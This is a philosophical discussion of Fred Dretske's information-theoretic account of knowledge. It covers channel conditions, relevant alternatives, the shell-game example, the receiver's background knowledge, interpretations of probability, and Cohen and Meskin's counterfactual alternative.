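Because informational content depends on law, it can distinguish between properties that always occur together. Suppose that, by accident, every sphere an animal ever meets is plastic. If a state of its brain depends on an object's being spherical but not on its being plastic, that state carries the information that the object is spherical but not the information that it is plastic. Dretske compared this with beliefs: believing that a man is your cousin differs from believing that he is Susan's husband, even if your cousin is Susan's husband. Philosophers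 call this feature of beliefs intentionality, and many of them have taken it as a mark of the mental, but on Dretske's account voltmeters and thermometers also have a little of it.

A signal cannot separate properties that are tied together by law. Nothing can be water without containing oxygen atoms, so any signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. This follows from the requirement, which Dretske defended against Suppes, that a signal make certain whatever it carries information about. If a signal makes water certain, and water guarantees oxygen, then the signal makes oxygen certain too. The same reasoning allows information to pass along a chain without loss. But a child can believe that there is water in the glass without believing anything about oxygen, so Dretske needed something more than information to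 explain what the child believes.

### A second definition

Much later in the 1981 book, Dretske explained what he meant by a probability of 1. He meant that a lawful regularity rules out the signal's occurring when s is not F. Scarantino treats this as a second definition:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if, given r, s must be F by virtue of a law of nature or logic.

Dretske offered this version as an interpretation of the original definition, but Scarantino points out that it cannot be one, because it omits k, the receiver's knowledge. The signal alone must now guarantee that s is F, whereas the original definition required only that the signal and k together make this certain.

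The two definitions give different results for Herman's children. Suppose a doctor already knows that all of them have measles, and then learns that Alice is one of them. Given what the doctor knows, the probability that Alice has measles rises to 1. By the original definition, the news that Alice is Herman's child carries the information that she has measles, at least for this doctor. By the definition in terms of law it does not, because no law connects being Herman's child with having measles. Dretske's remarks about the telephones suggest that he was torn between the two definitions. He granted that someone who knew of the coincidence could predict one call from the other, but insisted that the calls would still be independent.

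Leaving out k suits Dretske because he wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information. Scarantino agrees that a definition of information that does not mention knowledge is at least a candidate for doing this. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, is more doubtful. He suspects that a perfect correlation looks like information because anyone who knows about the correlation can observe the signal and infer the rest. This explanation relies on someone who knows things and makes inferences, so it cannot support a notion of information that is supposed not to depend on a knower. Timpson thinks only the success of the rest of Dretske's programme, his account of knowledge and belief, could show that the notion is adequate.

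The definition in terms of law is also much harder to satisfy. Scarantino notes that philosophers often take laws to hold very generally across space and time and to make no reference to particular individuals. Few everyday signals depend on their sources by laws of that kind. Even in the honest office, no law of nature guarantees that a memo naming Nancy arrives only if Nancy drew the short straw, because the memo depends on the habits of eight employees and a messenger. Read strictly, this definition therefore excludes the example Dretske used to introduce the subject.

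By 1988 Dretske no longer required a law. He required only some condition, "lawful or otherwise, that explains the persistence of the correlation". The honest office passes this test, because the employees' honesty explains why the names on the memos keep matching the draw. The telephones still fail it. Whether Herman's children pass depends on how they caught measles. If each caught it separately, nothing explains why they all have it. But measles is infectious, and in a real family one child probably gave it to the others. Being one of the children in the house during that outbreak might then carry the information after all.

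Scarantino considers this an improvement but thinks it does not go far enough, because Dretske still required a perfect correlation. Suppose the fuel is low nine out of ten times that a car's warning light comes on, and a mechanic can explain exactly why. On Dretske's account, the light still would not carry the information that the tank is nearly empty.

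## Deciding which possibilities count

A warning light that is wrong one time in ten fails Dretske's test, and a light that has never been wrong apparently fails it too, because its wire could short-circuit tomorrow. Springs weaken and people misperceive things, so no real signal seems to make anything strictly certain. If information requires a probability of 1, and knowledge requires information, then nobody knows much about the world. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem and considers it the most damaging problem for the original definition. Dretske said that worries of this kind were the only reason he knew for not setting the required probability at 1.

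### Channel conditions

His answer starts from how people judge instruments. The position of a voltmeter's pointer depends on the voltage, but also on the stiffness of a spring and on the electrical resistance of the leads. If the spring weakened, the pointer could stand at 10 when the voltage was 9. An engineer who works out how well the pointer follows the voltage takes the spring and the leads as they are and lets only the voltage vary. Dretske calls the circumstances that one holds fixed in this way channel conditions. In his late paper, Dretske used the letter B for them. Leaving aside what the receiver knows, a signal r then has to satisfy

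P(s is F given r and B) = 1

Chater illustrates the difference this makes with a voltmeter that malfunctions 5% of the time. Its readings are right with a probability of 0.95 if we count every occasion on which someone uses it, and with a probability of 1 if we count only the occasions on which it is working. For Dretske, the second figure determines what information a working meter carries.

A relevant alternative is a possibility that someone has to rule out to know something. Dretske held that possible failures of the channel conditions are not relevant alternatives. A prankster might interfere with a voltmeter, and a normal adult at a football game might be hallucinating it all, but Dretske set the probability of such things at 0. One can imagine them without contradiction, but no signal could rule out everything one can imagine. Anyone who treated every imaginable possibility as relevant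 would have to give up communication theory too, because one can measure how two things vary together only if other things stay fixed.

Dretske compared deciding which possibilities count to deciding whether a refrigerator is empty. A refrigerator with no food in it is empty, even though it contains air and dust. If every molecule counted as a thing, no refrigerator, room or pocket would ever be empty, and the word would be useless.

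The channel conditions have to hold, but the knower does not need to know that they do. Dretske thinks you can see what colour a wall is without checking that the lighting is normal, as long as it is normal. Philosophers call this kind of view externalism, because it lets knowledge depend on facts that the knower may be unaware of.

Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, objects that the definition now lets a signal carry too much information. If the sight of your hands makes it certain that you have hands, it also makes certain whatever follows from that, including that there is a material world. It would then carry the information that the sceptic is wrong, which Dretske himself denied any signal could carry. The definition does rule out carrying information about something already certain, but Jäger replies that Dretske takes scepticism seriously and so cannot treat its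 falsity as certain beforehand.

This reply seems to use two sets of possibilities at once. One possibility is that the spring has weakened just enough to put the pointer at 10 when the voltage is 9. If this has some probability before the reading, it still has some afterwards, so the reading does not make it certain that the voltage is 10. If it has no probability beforehand, the reading cannot carry the information that it is false. Either way, the reading does not carry the information that the spring is sound.

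### What one may hold fixed

Suppose someone has just put new batteries in a measuring instrument. New batteries are occasionally defective, but Dretske holds that if these are good, the chance of a defect adds nothing to the equivocation. Similarly, someone might have put a hallucinatory drug in his morning coffee, but as long as nobody did, he can see that there are bananas in the grocery store.

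A circumstance can't count as a channel condition just because it actually holds, or any lucky guess could be turned into information. The lazy messenger happened to write down the right name, and if we take that as given, his memo makes it certain that Herman drew the short straw. Dretske required channel conditions to be "fixed, stable, enduring", which excludes the messenger's luck.

Low probability is not enough to make an alternative irrelevant. In Dretske's example of the twins Jimmy and Johnny, if the boy at the door might be either of them, seeing him does not tell you that Jimmy is home, however rarely Johnny gets back so early. Suppose Johnny is back that early one afternoon in 10,000, and one new battery in 1,000 is defective. Dretske would then have us count the possibility of Johnny's early return but ignore that of a defective battery, even though the battery defect is ten times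 as likely.

Johnny seems to count as a relevant possibility, and a demon does not, because Johnny does sometimes come home early and demons never press doorbells. Dretske's own treatment of doorbells does not fit the alternative explanation that Johnny is another possible condition of the source, whereas a battery is part of the connection between source and signal. A demon at the button would be as much a condition of the source as Johnny is, yet according to Scarantino, Dretske counted the absence of a demon as a channel condition, along with the wires being intact.

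Scarantino uses the doorbell to argue that channel conditions do not solve the problem. In many places, children ring doorbells and run away often enough that one can't treat their absence as a stable condition. If they account for one ring in fifty, the probability that a visitor is at the door is only 0.98, so the ringing does not carry the information that there is a visitor. Scarantino thinks most signals of practical interest are like this, even granting Dretske's channel conditions.

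Dretske could say that the ringing still carries the information that someone is pressing the button, and that at a farmhouse with no children for miles around, it also carries the information that there is a visitor. Both points seem right, but they don't help people on ordinary streets decide whether it is worth getting up. A bell that is right 98% of the time is an excellent guide for that decision, so Scarantino gives up the demand for certainty.

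### Errors that remain when everything works

In the 1981 book, Dretske wrote that nobody would hesitate to say that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replied that 150 years of work on measurement error contradicted this. He thought the attendant could at most know what the gauge reads. He doubted even that, because psychologists have found that people's interpretation of a situation affects what they perceive in it.

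Dretske went on to discuss gauges that malfunction, but this does not answer Suppes. A weak spring is a cause of error that someone can find and correct. Physicists developed the theory of error partly to deal with the errors that remain after they have corrected every cause they can find. Holding the condition of the spring and the pipes fixed does not remove these errors, because they occur even when both are sound.

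Dretske did say that engineers would describe a good instrument as noiseless "given certain tolerances", which suggests that the attendant learns only that the pressure is within some range. But if errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, no range is certain to contain the actual pressure. With a standard error of 1 unit, about one reading in 1.7 million is wrong by more than 5 units. Ignoring errors that large would mean ignoring a possibility just because it is rare, which Dretske refused to do even for a lottery with a million tickets.

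He would do better to question the curve, which is an idealisation. The errors of a working gauge may have a limit, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. An attendant who sees a reading of 100 on a boiler that bursts at 300 could then know that the boiler is not about to burst. Suppes would still be right that the attendant does not know that the pressure is exactly 100.

### Which readings to count

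Even after settling the channel conditions, one has to decide which other signals to count when working out how reliable a channel is. The meter in Dretske's late paper raises this difficulty. It measures a quantity Q erratically above 100, and a user who doesn't suspect this trusts a reading of 84. The example works only if, as Dretske stipulates, no value above 100 can make the meter read 84. Otherwise the reading would be equivocal.

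The options that he listed for the memos lead to different answers here:

| Signals counted | Does 84 give the user the information that Q is 84? | What follows for scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Those that would make the user believe that Q is 84 | Yes | People can learn from faulty instruments as long as the fault does not affect the reading they trust |
| Those that would give the user any belief about Q | No, because the erratic readings count | Knowledge is rarer, but people can still get it from instruments that are accurate wherever they trust them |
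| Those that would give anyone any belief | No | Nobody knows anything, because misperception is always possible |

The argument for counting all the meter's readings is that the user's method is to believe whatever the meter reads, and this method would have failed at 104. Dretske connects this argument with the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a method gives knowledge only if it tracks the truth.

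In 1983, Dretske discussed someone so gullible that he would believe anyone who told him there were three elephants in your backyard. If he sees the elephants himself, he still knows they are there, because seeing and hearsay are clearly different methods and his gullibility affects only hearsay. It is less clear whether trusting a reading of 84 and trusting a reading of 104 are two methods or one, and nothing about the meter itself seems to settle this.

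Counting too few signals causes a problem with mathematics. The cube root of 27 could not have been anything but 3, so this fact generates 0 bits, and any signal carries that much. Dretske imagines an ignorant man called Bubba who assures someone that the cube root is 3. If this assurance is the only signal that counts, it seems the listener could learn the fact from it. One solution is to count everything Bubba might say on any subject. In 1981, Dretske avoided the problem by limiting his theory to facts that could have been otherwise.

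Under the 1981 definition, the reading of 84 carries the information that Q is 84, because Q is certain to be 84 given that reading. The other readings matter only to whether the user's trust in the meter is good enough for knowledge.

### Facts or interests

Dretske conceded in 1983 that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to be a channel condition. He argued that the concept of knowledge has the same element, so it is no objection to explaining knowledge in terms of information. This is a reasonable defence of his account of knowledge, but the pragmatic element is harder to reconcile with his claim that information existed before there were minds, since nobody then had purposes.

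Chater thinks the problem is more basic, because what a signal carries depends on what one holds fixed, whereas a coin has the same mass however one describes it. Suppose a man who lies half the time calls out the result of a coin toss, having decided this time to tell the truth. If one holds his decision fixed, his shout of "heads" makes heads certain. If one lets it vary, the probability of heads is 1/2. (Chater gives 75%, which would be right if the man guessed half the time instead of lying.) Chater concludes that no single choice of what to hold fixed is correct, so it makes no sense to say what a signal carries without specifying the choice. *Is Dretske's Theory of Information Naturalistically Grounded?* similarly argues that the theory is not grounded in the world that classical physics describes.

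Dretske can answer the coin example, because a decision to tell the truth just this once is not a stable condition. A simple altimeter is a harder case. It measures air pressure, which near sea level falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height. Its reading carries information about a climber's height if the weather is steady, and about the weather if the altimeter stays on a shelf at home. If both height and weather may change, a fall in pressure shows only that at least one of them has changed.

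Whether the weather is steady enough to rely on the altimeter depends on one's interests, although how steady it is does not. A pressure drift of 2 hectopascals during a climb makes the altimeter wrong by about 16 metres, which matters to a surveyor but not to most hikers. Interests therefore help decide which question one asks about a signal, but the answer still depends on how the world works. This preserves much of the objectivity that Dretske wanted, but it does not support the idea that a state has a single set of contents regardless of what one holds fixed.

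Dretske did not want conversation to determine which possibilities count. Philosophers called contextualists hold that the standards for knowledge rise when someone brings up a new way of being wrong. According to Jäger, Dretske objected that one could then take away a person's knowledge just by raising a doubt. The altimeter example supports his objection, since talking about a storm does not change the air pressure.

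### When conditions change

Suppose a hiker sets an altimeter correctly at the coast, and overnight the weather lowers the air pressure by 20 hectopascals. The next day the altimeter reads about 160 metres too high. The reading looks normal and carries no information about whether the weather has stayed the same. The hiker can discover the error by checking the altimeter against something that does not depend on the weather, such as a signpost that gives the height of a pass. If the altimeter is too high by a similar amount at every signpost, the likely cause is a changed condition rather than the random error that Suppes had in mind.

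*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) describes a man, Henry, who sees a barn from the road. Most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But suppose he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facsimiles that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry's eyesight is as good as before, but the look of a barn no longer makes it certain that he is seeing one. The facsimiles are a relevant possibility because they are actually in the district, even though Henry has never heard of them.

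Chater points out that whether a coin's landing heads means the Queen's head is facing up depends on which coins might be tossed. If every coin in a collection has the Queen on it, an honest shout of "heads" carries the information that her head is facing up. If half the coins have a king instead, the same shout makes this only 50% probable. A long record of success may not reveal this dependence. A thousand tosses with the first collection would not, because none of its coins has a king.

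## Allowing for what the receiver already knows

Someone who hears an honest shout of "heads" can learn that the Queen's head is facing up without checking the collection for coins that show a king, because channel conditions have to hold, but the receiver doesn't have to know that they do. But what receivers already know about the source can change what they can learn from a signal. Dretske therefore included k, the receiver's background knowledge about the possibilities at the source, in his definition of informational content.

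### The shell game

In Dretske's example, a peanut is under one of four shells, each equally likely. One player has looked under shells 1 and 2, found nothing, and put them back. A newcomer then joins him, knowing only that the peanut is under one of the four. Both watch as someone lifts shell 3, which is also empty.

| Event | First player's probability for shell 4 | Newcomer's probability for shell 4 |
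|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shell 1 is empty (only the first player sees this) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Shell 2 is empty (only the first player sees this) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shell 3 is empty (both see this) | 1 | 1/3 |

For the first player, lifting shell 3 raises the probability that the peanut is under shell 4 from 1/2 to 1, so it carries the information that the peanut is there. For the newcomer, the probability rises only from 1/4 to 1/3, so the same event does not carry that information. For both, it carries the information that the peanut is not under shell 3. The first player goes from two equally likely shells to one and gains 1 bit, while the newcomer goes from four to three and gains about 0.42 bits.

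Dretske gave a similar example from chess. Suppose you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If you already know that your opponent's other pieces occupy all but one of the remaining squares it could have moved to, you can tell where the knight is. Without that knowledge, you learn only that it isn't on that one square. Dretske concluded that the less people know, the more information a signal must carry for them to learn from it.

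Knowing more can also mean that a receiver gets no information from a signal. If the first player had peeked under shell 4 and seen the peanut, the lifting of shell 3 would have carried no information to him about where the peanut was.

Some psychologists thought that the earlier theory of information had failed because it had nothing like k, which represents what the receiver already knows. Chater quotes Ralph Haber, one of the 1983 commentators, who gave this as the reason for its failure in psychology. People who can read a script process its letters quite differently from people who see only lines and curves. Knowing the language also reduces the information a reader needs. It takes about 23.5 bits to identify five letters picked at random from the alphabet, but only 12 if the reader knows that the letters spell one of 4,096 equally likely words.

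Some facts that bear on a signal don't belong in k. In one of Chater's examples, a detective ignores a footprint in a flowerbed because the gardener often walks there. In fact, the gardener has spent the last two weeks working on the rhododendrons. The footprint may therefore carry the information that the murderer left through the window, even though the detective doesn't realise it.

Shells 1 and 2 really are empty, yet the newcomer's ignorance of this matters, while the detective's ignorance about the gardener does not. The likely reason is that the gardener's absence from the flowerbed is a channel condition, which held steadily for two weeks, whereas whether shells 1 and 2 are empty varies from game to game, so someone has to find it out each time. This distinction depends on a judgment about what counts as stable, which Dretske admitted was partly pragmatic.

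### Whether the definition is circular

Dretske wanted to explain knowledge as belief caused by information. If the information a signal carries depends on what the receiver knows, he seems to have explained knowledge in terms of knowledge. Dretske himself had objected to this kind of circularity in response to the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who had explained recognition in terms of information. Dretske replied that nobody can do that and then explain information in terms of learning or correct interpretation.

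The circularity was one of Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin's main objections in *An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* (2006). In their outline of the paper, which The Informational Turn's *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information* reproduces, they say that a definition that mentions what subjects believe conflicts with the purposes for which philosophers turned to information. Gilbert Harman's 1983 commentary was also about the relativity of information.

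Dretske answered that k is "dischargeable by recursive applications of the definition". For any knowledge in k, one can apply the definition again to the signal that produced it. The first player knows that shell 2 is empty because he saw that it was, and seeing it made this certain regardless of what he knew about shell 1. He learned about shell 1 from an earlier look, which did not depend on anything he knew about the other shells. Scarantino quotes Dretske as holding that one eventually reaches information that "does not depend on any prior knowledge about the source".

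But one might never reach a first piece of knowledge if two pieces each depended on the other. For example, a climber with an altimeter might use the weather to work out the height, and the height to work out the weather.

This problem doesn't arise when two facts guarantee each other. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, so any signal that carries the information that one is true also carries the information that the other is. Each piece of information is nested in the other, and nobody needs to know either first. But no law or definition connects the climber's height to the weather in this way.

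It might be better to accept that the climber in the circle knows neither thing. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he is aware, nobody ever spelled out Dretske's recursion in detail. But it is not hard to sketch a version that works upwards from no knowledge instead of downwards from k:

1. Begin with an empty k, and use Dretske's definition to work out what information each signal carries.
2. Put into k whatever the receiver comes to believe because of that information.
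3. Work out what signals carry given this larger k, add the resulting beliefs, and repeat.

A belief counts as knowledge only if it enters k after some number of steps. The first player's belief about shell 4 enters at the second step. The climber's beliefs never do, because with an empty k the altimeter shows only that the height or the weather has changed, and adding this to k doesn't show which. If the climber passes a signpost that gives the height, the height goes into k, and the altimeter then carries information about the weather. Beliefs that depend only on each other cannot enter k, so the account avoids an endless circle.

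The sketch works only if some signals carry information to a receiver who knows nothing about the source. Dretske's account helps here because it requires only that the channel conditions hold, not that the receiver knows they do. If the first player had to know that the light was normal and his eyes were working before he could learn that shell 1 was empty, this knowledge would have to be included in k, and explaining it would require an earlier signal. That signal would have its own channel conditions, which he would also have to know, so the explanation would never reach a first signal.

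The players' knowledge that there is a peanut under one of the shells also needs a source. They might have watched someone put it there without seeing which shell it went under. The second step uses the word "believe", and Dretske also wanted to explain belief in terms of information, so an animal's first beliefs have to develop from what its internal states carry when k is empty. He seems to have had this in mind, since he claimed that information already has traces of the features that mark out mental states "even without k".

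### Taking the knower out

Explaining the shell game may not require k, the term for what the receiver already knows. A commentary on Dretske's 1981 book at The Informational Turn, a blog on the philosophy of information, suggests treating all the uncoverings as one signal spread out over time. Lifting shell 3 alone does not make it certain that the peanut is under shell 4, but lifting shells 1, 2 and 3 does. The three uncoverings carry about 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit in favour of shell 4, which add up to the 2 bits generated by the peanut's being there. The players differ because one received the whole signal and the other received only the last part.

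This solution is neat but has trouble with forgetting. If the first player has forgotten what he saw under shell 1, the whole signal still reached him, yet he can no longer work out where the peanut is. To do so, he needs a current internal state that carries the information that shell 1 was empty. One could replace k with the information that the receiver's other internal states carry at the time. That would cover a forgetful player, and also a machine that one would hesitate to say knows anything, such as a probe (a small model trained to read a property of the input from a network's activations).

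Cohen and Meskin preferred to give a signal the same content for everyone. They allowed that when shell 3 turns out to be empty, both players may receive the information that the peanut is under shell 4. Only the first player learns where it is, because his knowledge also depends on what he received earlier from shells 1 and 2. They doubted that ordinary talk about information supports making it relative to a knower, and saw no reason for a technical notion to follow ordinary talk anyway.

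The drawback is that knowledge is no longer simply belief caused by the right information, because the newcomer might get the information, form the belief and still not know. It also seems odd to say that the newcomer has received the information that the peanut is under shell 4 when nothing that reached her counts against shells 1 and 2. A more modest way to give the event a single content is to say that it carries only the information that shell 3 is empty to both players, and that the first player infers the rest.

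The Informational Turn also suggests making the definition depend more on the receiver. Smoke would then carry the information that there is fire only to someone who could infer this, perhaps because earlier signals had taught them that smoke comes from fire. Dretske would not accept this, since he held that information is there whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. His definition also treats ignorance of the link between smoke and fire differently from the newcomer's ignorance of the shells. If smoke guarantees fire, the probability of fire given smoke is 1 for everyone, even people who don't know of the link. But for the newcomer, who knows only that shell 3 is empty, the probability of shell 4 is 1/3.

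The blog also suggests replacing the requirement that s's being F have a probability below 1 given k alone with a requirement that the receiver could not already have derived that s is F. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, and a planet could not have failed to be itself, so the probability that they are the same is 1 whatever anyone knows. By Dretske's definition no signal could carry this information, yet people did find it out. The change would allow a signal to carry it, and would also let people get information from a mathematical proof. But two receivers who knew the same facts could then get different information from the same signal because one was better at logic, which takes the theory even further from what Dretske wanted.

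### What "objective" can mean

In a late paper, Dretske wrote that the information things provide is independent of what anyone thinks, believes or knows. This is hard to reconcile with his shell game example, in which the information an event carries depends on what each player knows. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers use "objective" in several senses, and something can be objective in one sense but not in another.

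Calling information objective might mean that it would exist even if there were no minds. Dretske's definition allows this as long as k, what the receiver already knows, can be empty. Tree rings would then still carry information about a tree's age. Dretske conceded that there would perhaps be less information in a world where nobody knew anything, but pointed out that there would be none in a world without lawful regularities, however much its inhabitants knew.

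Calling information objective might mean only that the facts settle what a signal carries once the background is specified. Dretske defended this in 1988 by comparing information to weight: "A person's weight isn't subjective just because it is relative". Someone who weighs about 590 newtons on earth weighs about 97 on the moon, and neither figure depends on anyone's opinion. Similarly, it is not a matter of opinion that lifting shell 3 settles the peanut's location relative to what the first player knows but not relative to what the newcomer knows.

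Scarantino defends the same kind of objectivity. A tree is climbable for a squirrel, whatever anyone thinks about it, even though other animals may not be able to climb it. He also describes a case from the statistician I. J. Good in which background knowledge reverses what the evidence supports. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that are not crows. One also has 100 crows, all black, while the other has 1,000 black crows and one white crow. Seeing a black crow is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it counts against the claim that all crows are black. If the two worlds were equally likely beforehand, the probability that all crows are black falls from 1/2 to about 1/11.

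This cannot happen under Dretske's definition, because if a signal and some background make something certain, it stays certain as one adds further true background. Learning more can add to what a signal carries or make part of it redundant, but it cannot turn the signal into evidence for the opposite.

Finally, "objective" might mean that one can define information without mentioning anything mental. Dretske's explanation of knowledge depends most on this sense, and the comparison with weight does not help here, because weight is relative to a place, which is not mental, whereas information is relative to k, which is knowledge. Cohen and Meskin could agree that the facts settle what information each player gets from shell 3 and still complain that Dretske has explained knowledge in terms of itself. So he does need the recursion, or some other way to remove knowledge from the definition of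 information.

Scarantino gives up both the claim that information is independent of minds and the attempt to reduce knowledge to information. He thinks no theory can satisfy all of Dretske's aims. If information is what a suitable receiver could learn from a signal, it has to change with the receiver's background data. But he may concede more than he needs to. By "background data" he means any set of propositions, whether or not anybody knows them. If so, it was true before there were any players that shell 3 being empty, given that shells 1 and 2 were empty, would leave only shell 4. Minds determine which background matters for explaining someone's behaviour, but this does not make the relation itself depend on minds.

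Dretske's definition in terms of laws leaves out k and so counts as objective in all these ways, though few everyday signals satisfy it. Cohen and Meskin also aimed for a definition that was objective in all these ways. They used a counterfactual instead of probabilities, so that one event carries information about another only if the first would not have happened without the second. Whether they succeeded depends on how one decides what would have happened. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, this depends on which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and the similarities that matter vary with people's interests. Cohen and Meskin acknowledged this problem but did not think it was fatal.

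### What kind of probability

The peanut is already under one of the shells before anyone lifts one, so it is not obvious what a probability of 1/4 or 1/2 for shell 4 measures. Barry Loewer argued in his 1983 commentary, *Information and belief*, that none of the usual readings of probability suits Dretske's project. These readings treat a probability as someone's degree of belief, as how often something happens in a series of cases, or as a propensity, meaning the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome.

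Frequencies give the right numbers for the shell game. Over many games, the peanut is under shell 4 in a quarter of all games and in half of those where shells 1 and 2 are empty. But the present game belongs to both sets, since shells 1 and 2 are empty whether or not the newcomer knows it. The only reason to use one set for her and the other for the first player is that they know different things, so a theory that uses frequencies would still need k to choose between the sets.

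Scarantino discusses a related problem that the philosopher Ruth Millikan raised about bacteria that swim along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field north takes them down towards water with less oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, there is less oxygen in the opposite direction. When a bacterium's internal magnets point north, the probability that there is less oxygen that way is therefore high if one counts only northern bacteria, and lower if one counts bacteria all over the ocean. Millikan suggested counting the cases that the animal or its species has encountered. This is sensible, but as she recognised, it means natural signs exist only relative to an animal that could use them.

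Frequencies also help little with things that happen once. Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door is a sign that she is home from school, even if she has never dropped it there before. And a long-run frequency of 1 does not exclude mistakes. If a gauge is wrong on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th readings, and so on, the proportion of correct readings approaches 1 even though the errors never stop.

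A propensity reading deals better with coincidences, because tendencies depend on how things are physically arranged. But tendencies usually run from causes to effects. A nearly empty tank tends to switch on the warning light. Dretske's definition uses the probability that the tank is nearly empty given that the light is on, and the light has no tendency to empty the tank. Philosophers often call this difficulty Humphreys's paradox, after Paul Humphreys.

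According to The Informational Turn, Dretske's 1981 book assumed an objective reading of the probabilities without arguing for it. He thought they could also be read subjectively "with little or no change in the formal machinery", though the consequences for knowledge would differ.

Dretske's explanation of a probability of 1 as a lawful guarantee, elsewhere in the book, offers a better answer to Loewer. His definition only has to distinguish a probability of 1 from anything lower, so the meaning of 1/3 or 1/2 does not matter much. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) goes further and translates the definition from probabilities into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In this kind of definition, a signal carries the information that s is F if s is F in every relevant possibility that fits both the signal and k, but not in every one that fits k alone.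 For the first player, k leaves shells 3 and 4, and adding the signal leaves only shell 4. For the newcomer, k leaves all four shells, and adding the signal leaves 1, 2 and 4.

This gives the right results without using probabilities, though one still has to decide which possibilities are relevant. But it provides no numbers. Anyone who wants to say that the newcomer gained 0.42 bits, or that a warning light makes a nearly empty tank 90% probable, still has to give the interpretation of probability that Loewer asked for.

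Cohen and Meskin counted avoiding probabilities among the advantages of their theory. Demir (2008), in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities*, replied that none of these advantages is real and that there is no reason to give up the probabilistic theory. On this point he seems to be right, because it is at least as hard to say what makes a counterfactual true as what makes a probability statement true. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it might equally have been under shell 1, 2 or 3, so it is unclear whether shell 3 would still have been empty.

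Scarantino prefers two interpretations of probability that make it relative to evidence. In the first, which he takes from Rudolf Carnap, a probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anybody thinks. In the second, objective Bayesianism, it is the degree of belief that is rational given the evidence, so if two people with the same evidence disagree about a probability, at least one of them is mistaken. Both interpretations explain why the probability of shell 4 is different for the two players, and both apply to Suzy's mitten.

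Scarantino can accept these readings because he doesn't try to reduce knowledge to information. Dretske would find it harder to accept them, because he wanted information to replace justification. If information depends on what it is rational to believe, it depends on something very close to justification.

Treating a probability as just a person's degree of confidence would have strange results. Suppose the employer trusts the lazy messenger completely. When the employer reads "Herman", his confidence that Herman drew the short straw rises from 1/8 to 1, so the memo would carry that information to him whenever it was true. About one week in eight, he would know who had drawn the short straw from a name the messenger had picked at random. A nervous employer who always allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of error could never learn anything from the memos, even if the office were perfectly honest.

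Dretske meant degrees of rational expectation, which would exclude some of these cases. An employer with good evidence that the messenger was guessing could not rationally be certain of the name. Suppose instead that the employer had excellent but misleading evidence that the messenger was careful. He might then be as confident as the evidence allowed, and the name might happen to be right. If that were enough for the memo to inform him, he would know who had drawn the short straw even though, like Gettier's Smith, he was right only by luck.

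## Choosing an account when the correlation is imperfect

Many signals are unreliable even when nobody is guessing or lying. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and scientists say that it carries information about eagles, but a monkey may also give it when a vulture flies over. Suppose someone watches a troop on 1,000 occasions, with these (invented) results:

| | Eagle | No eagle | Total |
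|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| No call | 5 | 920 | 925 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An eagle is nearby on 50 of the 1,000 occasions, and on 45 of the 75 when a monkey calls, so the call raises the probability of an eagle from 0.05 to 0.6. By Dretske's definition, the call still does not carry the information that an eagle is nearby. Appealing to channel conditions doesn't change this, because vultures are a normal part of the monkeys' surroundings.

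Scarantino quotes Dretske's suggestion that a signal which gives a state a probability of 0.8 carries the information that the source is probably in that state. The monkey's call would then carry the information that there is probably an eagle. But this describes only the probability after the call. If an eagle were present 60% of the time whether or not a monkey called, there would probably be an eagle after each call, yet nobody could learn anything about eagles from the calls.

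### What would have happened without the eagle

Cohen and Meskin's theory does without probabilities. By their 2006 definition, x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if this conditional is non-vacuously true:

if y had not been G, x would not have been F

The definition includes "non-vacuously" to deal with facts that could not have been otherwise. Philosophers usually count a conditional as true if its antecedent is impossible, whatever its consequent. "If 7 had not been prime, the monkey would not have called" would therefore count as true, and without the qualification every alarm call would carry the information that 7 is prime.

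Suppose a monkey calls because it has seen an eagle, and the sky would otherwise have been empty. Without the eagle it would not have called, so its call carries information about the eagle, regardless of the 30 false alarms on other days. If a vulture was also overhead and would have made the monkey call anyway, the call carries no information about the eagle. A false alarm also carries no information about an eagle, since the theory relates only events that actually happen. Calls that sound identical to the troop can therefore differ in the information they carry.

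Cohen and Meskin's theory gives different results from Dretske's definition with a lower threshold. Under that definition, buying a ticket in Chater's lottery would carry the information that the ticket will lose. On Cohen and Meskin's theory it does not, because the buyer would have bought the ticket even if it had been going to win. The alarm call is a much less reliable sign, but it can still carry information about an eagle because it depends on the eagle.

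In 2008 Scarantino used the shell game to argue against this theory. The first player learns where the peanut is, yet shell 3 might still have been empty if the peanut had been elsewhere, so the theory seems to miss a clear case of information. One could reply that the first player has already ruled out shells 1 and 2, which leaves shell 3 as the only alternative. Limiting the alternatives this way makes the conditional true, but it also makes information depend on what the player knows, which Cohen and Meskin wanted to avoid.

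Demir argued in the same year that the theory violates the conjunction principle, because it allows a signal to carry the information that A and the information that B without carrying the information that both are true. Cohen and Meskin defended the theory in a reply, and the standard logic of counterfactuals supports them on conjunction. Suppose there would have been no signal if A had been false, and no signal if B had been false. If A and B had not both been true, at least one would have been false, so there would have been no signal. *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*, a set of notes on philosophical logic, lists this inference among the rules of the minimal system for reasoning about conditionals.

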